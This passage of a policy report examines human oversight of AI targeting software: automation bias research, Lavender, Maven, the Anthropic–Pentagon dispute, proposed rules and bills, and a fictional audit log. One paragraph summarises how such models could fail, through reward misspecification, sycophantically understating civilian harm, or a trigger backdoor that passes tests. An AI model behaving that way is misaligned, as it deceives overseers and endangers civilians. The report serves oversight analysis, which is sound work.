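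*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives another reason not to apply laboratory results directly to professionals. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, so expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

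People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably too high. The researchers say they analyzed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their published totals (1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets) nearly match the number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser (about 1,560 and 524). Participants who were right, received correct advice and kept their answer may therefore have been counted as distrusting the algorithm.

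Human advisers can have just as much influence. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. After their assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 49 percent of the cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 48 percent of those with a human. When the assistant then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked again.

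This suggests that a commander who defers to software might also have deferred to a persuasive staff officer. Unlike the software, a staff officer can prepare only a few proposals a day and can answer questions about each one.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed accounts of quick approval in combat come from Israel's war in Gaza. Besides the scoring program Lavender, Israeli forces used the Gospel, which reportedly proposed buildings and other structures as targets. The Gospel produced potential targets so fast that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

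Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets at one stage. An anonymous Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His account is about Lavender and does not show how long anyone spent on the Gospel's proposals.

Sources in the original *+972 Magazine* investigation said the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate, and that officers mostly confirmed only that the target was a man. If that accuracy held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Not everyone on the list was attacked, and nobody outside the military has been able to repeat the accuracy check.

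The Israeli military denied to the *Guardian* that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the database was not a list of people approved for attack.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports were probably wrong to say operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They attribute Lavender's use to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Their judgment is based on press reporting, as is much of what outsiders know about the program.

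Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander can set a low threshold and an officer can still approve each name in 20 seconds. In either case, the most important decision may have come before the officer saw a name. If commanders accept a list that is wrong one time in ten, a quick look at each name will remove only the obvious mistakes, because confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he belongs to an armed group.

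### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was standing a few meters away and died, according to his brother.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. The Defense Department later acknowledged one civilian death in the strikes, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi. His family received a letter of condolence that did not describe the strike. It was dated January 29, 2025, almost a year after his death.

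When Airwars and the *Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Both answers could be true if investigators had no record of which software staff had used, though Airwars sees a contradiction. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments, says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

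Marijan describes al-Rawi as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which the use of AI in targeting was officially acknowledged. This is a slight overstatement, because Moore was speaking about the night's targets in general. Most sources called al-Rawi a civilian, but one listed him among a militia's "martyrs", so Airwars originally counted him only in its higher casualty estimate.

There is good evidence that an American strike killed al-Rawi and that the military used AI to help find targets that night. That AI helped find this target is only an inference, and there is no public evidence that an AI error caused his death. The software could have labeled the car correctly while staff missed a man standing beside it. No public record shows what the officer who approved the strike saw or how long they had to decide.

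### The case for human approval

Defenders of current practice can point out that most of these experiments test one person using one machine, while an armed force has several layers of review. NATO's targeting cycle, for example, includes a validation board, legal advice and a final identification by the crew, all under rules of engagement. If one person rushes an approval, the other checks remain.

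Targeting without AI also kills civilians by mistake. Holbrook and colleagues note that official reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from American drone strikes, and that independent estimates reach the low thousands. They presume that human cognitive biases contributed to many of these deaths. Rejecting useful software could therefore lead to more deaths.

Software can also give analysts more time for checking. If a program gathers the data that once took up most of their day, they could spend far longer on each target even if the headquarters works faster overall.

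People who defer too readily to a machine may still decide better than they would alone. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who relied on the chatbot as much as the participants did would have outscored people working alone, on average, if it had been right more than about 36 percent of the time. The threshold was low because the puzzles were hard. It would be much higher for an experienced analyst who is usually right without help.

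These are strong arguments, but two of them depend on how a headquarters uses the software. Several reviews help most when the reviewers have different information. Suppose each of three reviewers catches half of all wrong targets. If they work independently, one wrong target in eight gets through, but if all three read the same summary and miss the same mistakes, half of the wrong targets get through.

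Armed forces can also use the time saved to strike more targets. If software cuts the share of wrong targets from 10 percent to 5 percent, and a force then strikes 300 targets a day instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 a day to 15. The pace of the Iran campaign suggests that armed forces value speed at least as much as longer review.

A program can also improve accuracy without keeping people in control. A commander who approves everything a very good program recommends may make fewer mistakes than one who examines each target, but the program is then choosing the targets. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and legal question that measuring accuracy cannot answer.

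### Which evidence comes from language models?

Most of the military evidence comes from other kinds of system. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers wrote the advice in advance and presented it as coming from an algorithm. The robot in the drone simulation gave random opinions. Lavender reportedly scored people from surveillance data. Moore attributed the February 2024 targeting to computer vision, months before Claude became part of Maven.

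Shaw and Nave tested a language model, but on puzzles and with members of the public. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as a clear demonstration of the effect "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

Medical studies offer closer evidence about professionals, but their results are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model apparently made too little use of its good advice.

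*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. In the clinical trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not receive one. The doctors evidently did not copy the assessment, though some may have ignored it.

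Unlike a yellow box on a drone image, a language model can also explain its recommendation in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence on how an officer with eleven minutes would judge a well-written paragraph about a launcher comes from studies using puzzles, hospital cases and pictures of aircraft.

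## Where do governments, companies and researchers propose to draw the line?

The main American proposals would all allow a language model to rank targets, revise a plan or time a strike, as long as a person approves each result. They differ on software that acts without approval, and on what the military should have to do before it relies on software that only advises. Anthropic tried to set the limit in a contract. Researchers have proposed a wider definition of an autonomous weapon and separate rules for decision support, and Congress is considering bills that combine the two.

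### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

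On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. Within a week Trump and Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures. On March 6 the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

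*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei was concerned the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in lawful operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) takes the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a system it depends on.

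Even if the Pentagon had no plans to put Claude in autonomous weapons, someone would still have had to decide what Anthropic's prohibition covered. It is hard to say whether a phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" includes an AI agent in a headquarters.

#### Did Anthropic's limit cover planning support?

Anthropic's restricted terms for military sales probably did not rule out planning support in ordinary use. Claude supplied Maven's language functions while those terms applied, which suggests that neither side thought they barred searching or summarizing intelligence or helping to plan. Under them, the agent in the fictional headquarters could have ranked the forty targets and proposed the strike on the launcher, because the commander approved the result.

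The word "warfare" is open to interpretation, though. A ban on autonomous weapons would apply to particular weapon systems, but "autonomous warfare" could also describe a headquarters in which an agent picks the target, the command software passes it on, and a missile with no autonomy hits it. If the commander approves attacks on "any launcher in this valley today" and the agent finds the launchers, Anthropic could call that lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon could answer that a commander approved every attack.

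A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" term has no say in that argument. The January order applied to vendors generally, so OpenAI and xAI, whose models replaced Claude in Maven, presumably accepted some version of the term. Unless a supplier negotiated something narrower, its contract limits ranking, replanning and timing only as far as the law does. The supplier would also have no say if officials relaxed Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy and not a statute.

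#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the government relied on two different procurement laws for its two designations of the company. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and won in California. The judge there called the government's record "slim" and set the designation aside on August 27, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing its views on AI.

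Anthropic has so far lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court still refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime. On September 25 it ruled for the government, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorized.

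At the May hearing, Katsas had also worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unlike distrust of Anthropic, which is a reason to exclude that company, unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every supplier's language model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

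Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

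Neither case is likely to settle where planning support ends. The judges are deciding how far the government may go in excluding a supplier, and they can do that without defining "lethal autonomous warfare".

### A definition that includes command software

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, researchers at CSIS, propose changing the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether the agent is built into a munition or is "the software that commands one".

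Their argument starts from the existing American definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Command software can already combine sensor data and assign tasks, and they expect it will soon choose targets and when to strike them without an operator. Software that does this meets the directive's definition, even if it runs only on a server at headquarters. If the rules cover only the drone, they say, the testing and accountability requirements will not apply to the software that makes the lethal decision. In support, they cite NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered the directive's revision, because it requires AI systems to be controllable as well as the munitions they direct.

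The CSIS definition would resolve a case that the current directive leaves open, in which an agent picks a building and sends the coordinates to a missile. The agent alone would be an autonomous weapon if ordering a missile to attack counts as engaging the target. Bondar and Mande clearly mean it to count, but that would have to be explicit in a directive.

#### What else would it sweep in?

Bondar and Mande also describe the result more loosely. They write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is a much wider test than their definition, as a few kinds of headquarters software show:

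| Software | Can it select and engage targets by itself? | Can its actions lead to a kill? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that adds launchers to the plan and sends drones to attack them | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that ranks targets for an officer | No | Yes |
| Program that reroutes armed drones to keep them apart | No | Yes |
| Agent that decides which artillery battery gets ammunition first | No | Yes |
| Program that translates intercepted messages | No | Yes, if staff act on the translation |

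Even the narrower test could cover many systems. If a ranking agent runs on a platform that can also send strike orders, and only a setting prevents the agent from using that function, the agent is arguably capable of selecting and engaging targets.

The Pentagon's reviewers would have more work. If 1% of Maven's 100,000 users each built one agent a year, officials would have to classify about four new agents every working day. For each agent that needed the full review, three senior officials would have to give their approval twice.

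That conflicts with the rest of the CSIS paper, in which Bondar and Mande urge the United States to field command software faster. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. They call for better evaluation of AI systems but do not propose a lighter review for low-risk software. Their definition would be easier to apply if it covered only software that can send a weapon against a target no person has determined. It would then exclude an ammunition planner and an agent that sends its ranked list to an officer.

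They also address the Anthropic dispute by proposing that the military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". Ownership would stop a company from withdrawing the software, but the military would still depend on a supplier if the software ran on a commercial language model.

### Separate rules for software that advises

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that software which only advises needs rules too, because it can "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They do not propose changing the definition of a weapon.

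They give an example much like the one about the fictional headquarters. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets, and it returns a list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. One analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then suggests the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in the area. The system reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates its harm estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

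In this example the system works well. It has ranked targets, revised a plan and responded to a shorter deadline, and people have made each decision knowing what they were accepting. If it had left out the sentence about the blast radius, they would have approved the same strike without that knowledge.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways such systems could fail. A model whose trainers rewarded the wrong thing might rank minor targets above important ones because minor targets are easier to confirm. A model that tells people what they want to hear might understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have seen these weaknesses in experiments with advanced models, which is a reason to test for them but doesn't show that they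 have affected a real strike.

The memo proposes four requirements for human oversight:

- The military would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force.
- Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
- Staff would keep logs and the model's readable reasoning, so that others could audit its output.
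- Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

It also calls for purchasing standards, training and more research on security. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would put the oversight rules in Directive 3000.09, separate from its definition of an autonomous weapon. The department would then have to drop or narrow the directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems.

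Reviewing every target at every stage appears feasible even at the pace of the Iran campaign. Suppose software had proposed all of the roughly 340 targets struck on an average day, and each needed five ten-minute reviews. That is about 283 hours of work, or 35 people on eight-hour shifts. The first day, with 1,000 targets, would have required just over 100 people. The Iraq War targeting cell had far more staff, at 2,000, although the work would grow if operators also had to review all the candidates that were not struck.

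The rule covers only the targets that software generates, so an officer could follow it and still never learn about a launcher that the software failed to list.

Blanchard and Bruun divide a program's output into descriptions, forecasts and recommendations. Rules could vary with the type of output, so that only programs that make recommendations, such as proposing a strike, face the full set. Programs that only describe, such as by labeling trucks, would still need testing, because a false label can mislead everyone who handles the target afterward.

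Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to sort AI models by how it uses them. Assessors must set the level of scrutiny according to "ultimate use case-based risk". Basumallik and colleagues note that the act does not define the phrase. If the Pentagon decided that ranking targets was a high-risk use, it could require strict testing of a ranking agent without deciding whether the agent was a weapon.

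### Bills in Congress

The most detailed bill is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, 2026. It repeats almost word for word the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. At least one other Senate bill, S. 4656, uses the same wording.

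The bill's main novelty is that its review covers any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops or fields. Before prototyping and again before use, the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify, among other things, that each design lets "commanders, operators, and analysts" exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive mentions only commanders and operators. Analysts rarely fire weapons, so their inclusion suggests that the drafters had in mind software used earlier in the targeting cycle.

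The bill's list of exceptions puts this in doubt. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to describe headquarters software. But the list introduces all its entries as categories "of autonomous weapon systems", and every autonomous weapon system is a weapon system. Read literally, the exception exempts nothing, and the ranking agent needs a review. If it instead exempts all software that is not a weapon, much of the bill's review requirement for AI capabilities no longer applies. The bill defines "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" but not "artificial intelligence capability", so its definitions do not settle which reading is correct.

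Other parts of the bill also suit targeting software poorly. It sorts weapons into two levels by the danger to human life if they fail, but it sorts AI capabilities by whether they use protected personal data and whether a failure would severely affect their mission. AI capabilities at the higher level must have a privacy assessment. A ranking agent that endangered civilians could therefore get the higher rating because it mattered to the mission or held medical records, but not because of the danger.

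Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". Maven changed language models within months, so it would matter a great deal whether a new model counts as a similar variant of the old one.

The bill would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to carry out certain surveillance and targeting of people in the United States without a warrant, or to use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Two of these prohibitions resemble Anthropic's limits, but the one on weapons is weaker. It would allow lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic's terms ruled out entirely, as long as there was an appropriate level of human judgment. Congress would be borrowing that standard from the Pentagon.

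#### The Senate and House defense bills

The Coons–Reed bill matters mainly because the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the 2027 defense act, finished on June 10. According to Liang, the committee tried to explain in the draft what appropriate judgment requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The department would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic", which a reviewer could use to see how a program had ranked its targets. It would also have to track failures and near misses in a central repository.

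The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that these systems work in realistic conditions. The department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's draft prohibits AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting. The draft therefore still allows AI in planning, including the choice of targets.

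The House bill directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues as the Senate's, but it is less detailed and leaves the Pentagon more discretion over what the limits should be. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because members worried about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. The House text may therefore address planning support more directly than the Senate's.

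Neither text had become law by the most recent public accounts. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The same month, a Senate vote to open debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes in favor it needed (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited that draft by its bill number. The two chambers must agree on one text, and the provisions on AI could change or disappear before they do.

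### Ranking, replanning and timing under each proposal

Three events in the fictional headquarters show how the proposals differ. In the first, the agent ranks forty targets and the commander approves ten. In the second, the agent sends a drone against a launcher that nobody has approved as a target. In the third, the scheduling software moves an approved strike from 02:00 to 08:00, when more civilians will be nearby, without anyone approving the change.

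| Proposal | Ranks targets for approval | Attacks an unapproved launcher | Delays an approved strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Allowed | Probably prohibited | Probably allowed |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| CSIS definition | Not an autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target |
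| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Allowed, with reviews and records | Breaks the rule that operators review each target | No specific rule on timing |
| Coons–Reed bill | Needs verification, unless the exception applies | Needs verification, if the agent and drone count as one weapon system or the agent as an AI capability | Verification would check that attacks keep to the intended time, unless the exception applies |

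The proposals differ most over the unapproved launcher, which the CSIS definition and the memo's review rule deal with most clearly. The delayed strike gets the least attention, although it could kill more civilians than the commander had accepted. CSIS lists deciding "when" to strike among the things command software can do, but its definition requires the software to select the target. The Coons–Reed bill comes closest to covering the delayed strike, because it requires a system to complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". That requirement comes from the rules for autonomous weapons. It would apply to scheduling software in a headquarters only if the software counts as an "artificial intelligence capability" and does not fall under the exception for systems that are not weapons.

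## Which of the proposed lines can be checked?

Inspectors can check a line that depends on a recorded event or a software permission, such as whether a named officer approved a target before an aircraft released its weapon. They cannot tell from the same records whether the officer's judgment was "meaningful" or "appropriate", because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether those words apply. Most of the evidence is on classified networks, so an armed force can check itself far more easily than anyone else.

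### What makes a line checkable?

A line is checkable if it depends on an event or permission that leaves a record, and if two inspectors with the same record would reach the same answer. For example, "The commander approved this launcher before the release" is checkable because the log either contains an earlier approval or does not.

Inspectors cannot check whether a strike involved "appropriate levels of human judgment." Suppose a commander spends eight minutes on the launcher request, watches the drone video and approves the strike. One inspector considers that appropriate, while another thinks the commander should have waited for a second sensor. More records would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what happened. American officials keep the word "appropriate" flexible on purpose. The standard of "meaningful human control" leaves inspectors with the same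 problem.

Vague standards are still useful. Courts regularly apply words like "reasonable", and the law of war's limit on civilian harm requires a judgment that logs cannot provide. A vague standard can also state the purpose of a set of more precise rules. A rule that is easy to check can still be worthless, such as one that requires officers to press the approval button twice.

### Six rules

Four of the rules in the table adapt published proposals. The rules on additions and expiry are this report's own synthesis, based on the problems that replanning and delayed strikes create. Neither appears in this form in any of the main American proposals.

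| Rule | Evidence needed | Who could inspect it | Operational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person approves each target before release | Name, time and target position for each approval; release time from the weapon | The armed force and cleared auditors; other states later, from sealed records | Enough authorized officers must be on duty; most autonomous attacks become impossible |
| Every addition to the approved list needs a new approval | All versions of the list, with the account that made each change | The armed force and cleared auditors | Some fleeting targets escape, especially if the radio link fails |
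| Approvals expire after a set time or a material change | Approval times, target positions and later reports on the target | The armed force and cleared auditors | Staff repeat reviews and may miss a chance to strike |
| The model has no permission to command weapons | Account permissions, their history and a test order | The armed force and cleared auditors; the supplier, if it has access | Every strike needs a further step by a person |
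| Reviewers have a minimum time for each decision | Times at which the reviewer opened and approved each file | The armed force and cleared auditors | Every urgent strike waits at least that long |
| The armed force keeps decision records for independent audit | The records, with a means of detecting alterations | Auditors outside the chain of command | Storage, staff and a greater risk of leaks |

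The rule on named approval follows Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want one accountable person for each engagement. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australia's defense policy already has a similar requirement: each AI-enabled function must have an identifiable accountable officer, and staff must document every delegation. The rule works only if each approval identifies a particular target. Otherwise an order to attack "any launcher in this valley" would satisfy it. Compliance would not show whether the decision was made carefully. The rule would also go beyond American policy and need an exemption for defensive guns like the Phalanx.

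The rule on additions applies earlier, when the plan changes. An inspector who compares versions of the list can find a target that software added without approval, even if nobody attacked it. But the rule would let software swap one approved target for another, and when weapons are scarce, that choice determines which targets survive.

The strike on the school in Minab shows both the value and the weakness of expiry dates for approvals. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite images had revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An expired approval would have forced another review, but the reviewer could have renewed it from the same outdated file. The evidence therefore needs an expiry date as well. "Material change" also needs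 a definition that inspectors can apply, such as a move of more than 500 meters or a higher estimate of civilian harm, although the rule would still miss any change that nobody noticed.

The rule on permissions comes closest to a proposal in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), under which models produce "structured outputs, not executable commands" and only authorized people turn those outputs into decisions. This rule is perhaps the easiest of the six to test, since an inspector can log in with the model's account, try to send a strike order to a simulated weapon and see whether the software blocks it. But the model may still be able to command weapons without sending an order, if it can edit the target list and other software sends weapons to whatever is on the list. Inspectors would therefore also need to trace every program that acts on the model's output.

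Record keeping has the widest support. Marijan wants documentation that "supports independent review, not just internal record keeping". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that an agent's log include its inputs, the tools it used, its results, the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping logs consistent when several agents work together.

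Of the six, only this last rule would help an inspector learn what a ranking left out. The other five apply to targets that reached an approved list, or to what happened afterward. But keeping a record does not mean that anyone exercised judgment. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) says that logs under the European Union's AI Act can support human oversight but do not amount to it by themselves. The Act covers record keeping and human oversight in separate articles.

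#### The Australian drafts

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with ninety seconds to decide on a target recommended by an ally's AI. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article says no published Australian doctrine sets a standard for that moment, and it drafts five procedures for units to adapt:

- The operator says the recommendation, confidence score, model name and data source aloud, and the commander acknowledges each one.
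- Staff flag a recommendation if its data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if somebody recently updated the model.
- A second authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- After the strike, the unit records the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any warning about training data.

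Inspectors could check most of this from a recording and a few log entries. They could confirm that the legal officer asked all five questions, but two lawyers might disagree about the answers. The drafts also let each unit set the most important numbers, such as the level of risk that requires a second authority, and inspectors can't check compliance with those numbers until the unit sets them.

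### Auditing a day in the fictional headquarters

Suppose the fictional headquarters has adopted all six rules. Approvals last twelve hours and lapse if the target moves more than 500 meters, and every decision must take at least two minutes. An auditor receives this log:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | Headquarters | Commander opens the files on targets 1 to 10 |
| 06:00 | Headquarters | Commander approves targets 1 to 10 at their listed positions |
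| 12:00 | Headquarters | Agent proposes a launcher as target 11 and asks to divert the aircraft assigned to target 6 |
| 12:02 | Headquarters | Commander opens the request |
| 12:08 | Aircraft | Receives order to attack target 11 |
| 12:09 | Aircraft | Releases weapon at target 11 |
| 12:10 | Headquarters | Commander approves target 11 and the diversion; duty officer then sends the order |
| 15:22 | Headquarters | Agent changes the position of target 7, a mobile radar, by 900 meters |
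| 15:26 | Headquarters | Duty officer sends order to attack target 7 |
| 15:40 | Drone | Releases weapon at the new position of target 7 |

The commander approved the launcher strike before the aircraft released its weapon, although the recorded times are in the reverse order, which would be a serious breach. The aircraft recorded the release at 12:09, and the approval was recorded at 12:10. But the aircraft also recorded receiving the order at 12:08, two minutes before headquarters recorded sending it, so the two clocks disagree. The order of events is clear even without correcting the clocks, because the duty officer sent the order after the commander approved the target, and the aircraft received it before releasing the weapon.

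The commander approved the radar as target 7 that morning, the approval was less than ten hours old, and an officer sent the strike order. But the approval had lapsed when the radar's position changed by 900 meters, and nobody renewed it. The strike was therefore a breach, even though the agent never commanded a weapon and the duty officer may have assumed that the morning's approval still applied. A program that only matched target numbers would not detect the breach.

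The breach means that no authorized person decided whether the object at the new position was the same radar, or whether its new surroundings made an attack unacceptable. The attack may still have been lawful, since the radar may have been a valid target in both places, with no civilians near either.

The commander had the ten morning files open for 40 minutes, an average of four minutes each, but the log doesn't show how the commander divided that time. The commander may have spent half an hour on one file and about a minute on each of the others.

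### What can an average hide?

The problem grows with the number of targets. Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours each and approve 1,000 targets between them. They have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target, if nobody takes a break. That sounds adequate for many targets, but the same staffing could produce very different reviews:

| How the work is divided | Time available |
|---|---|
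| Evenly | 14.4 minutes for each target |
| Reviewers rush 900 targets and study 100 | 1 minute for each of the 900, and 135 minutes for each of the 100 |
| 400 requests arrive in the first hour | 3 minutes for each of the 400, and 22 minutes for each of the other 600 |
| Three reviewers check every target | 4.8 minutes for each review |
| One commander gives every final approval | 43 seconds for each target |

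The second and third rows still average 14.4 minutes. An armed force could truthfully report that average even if reviewers approved nine out of ten targets after one minute each.

Real operations have been slower, and could be much faster. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The same 20 reviewers would have had 28.8 minutes for each target. But Airwars reports that the former head of the geospatial agency said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If people had to review them all, the reviewers would have 72 seconds for each.

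Inspectors therefore need to know the time spent on each decision, and a rule must set a minimum, not an average. The best-known proposal, five seconds, comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants Congress to put the minimum into law. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the situation, and understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. The paper draws an upper limit from research on combat identification, which found that delaying position updates by about ten seconds made identification noticeably worse.

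Neither kind of study measured how long an officer needs to judge a target. Drivers have to understand the road in front of them, which is much simpler than deciding whether a building is a command post. The ten-second figure is about old data and is little guide to how long people should think. Under a five-second rule, one officer could still approve 1,000 targets in 84 minutes. ARI itself cites a case from the 2003 Iraq war in which just under ten seconds was not enough time for a Patriot missile operator, and the crew shot down a friendly Tornado jet.

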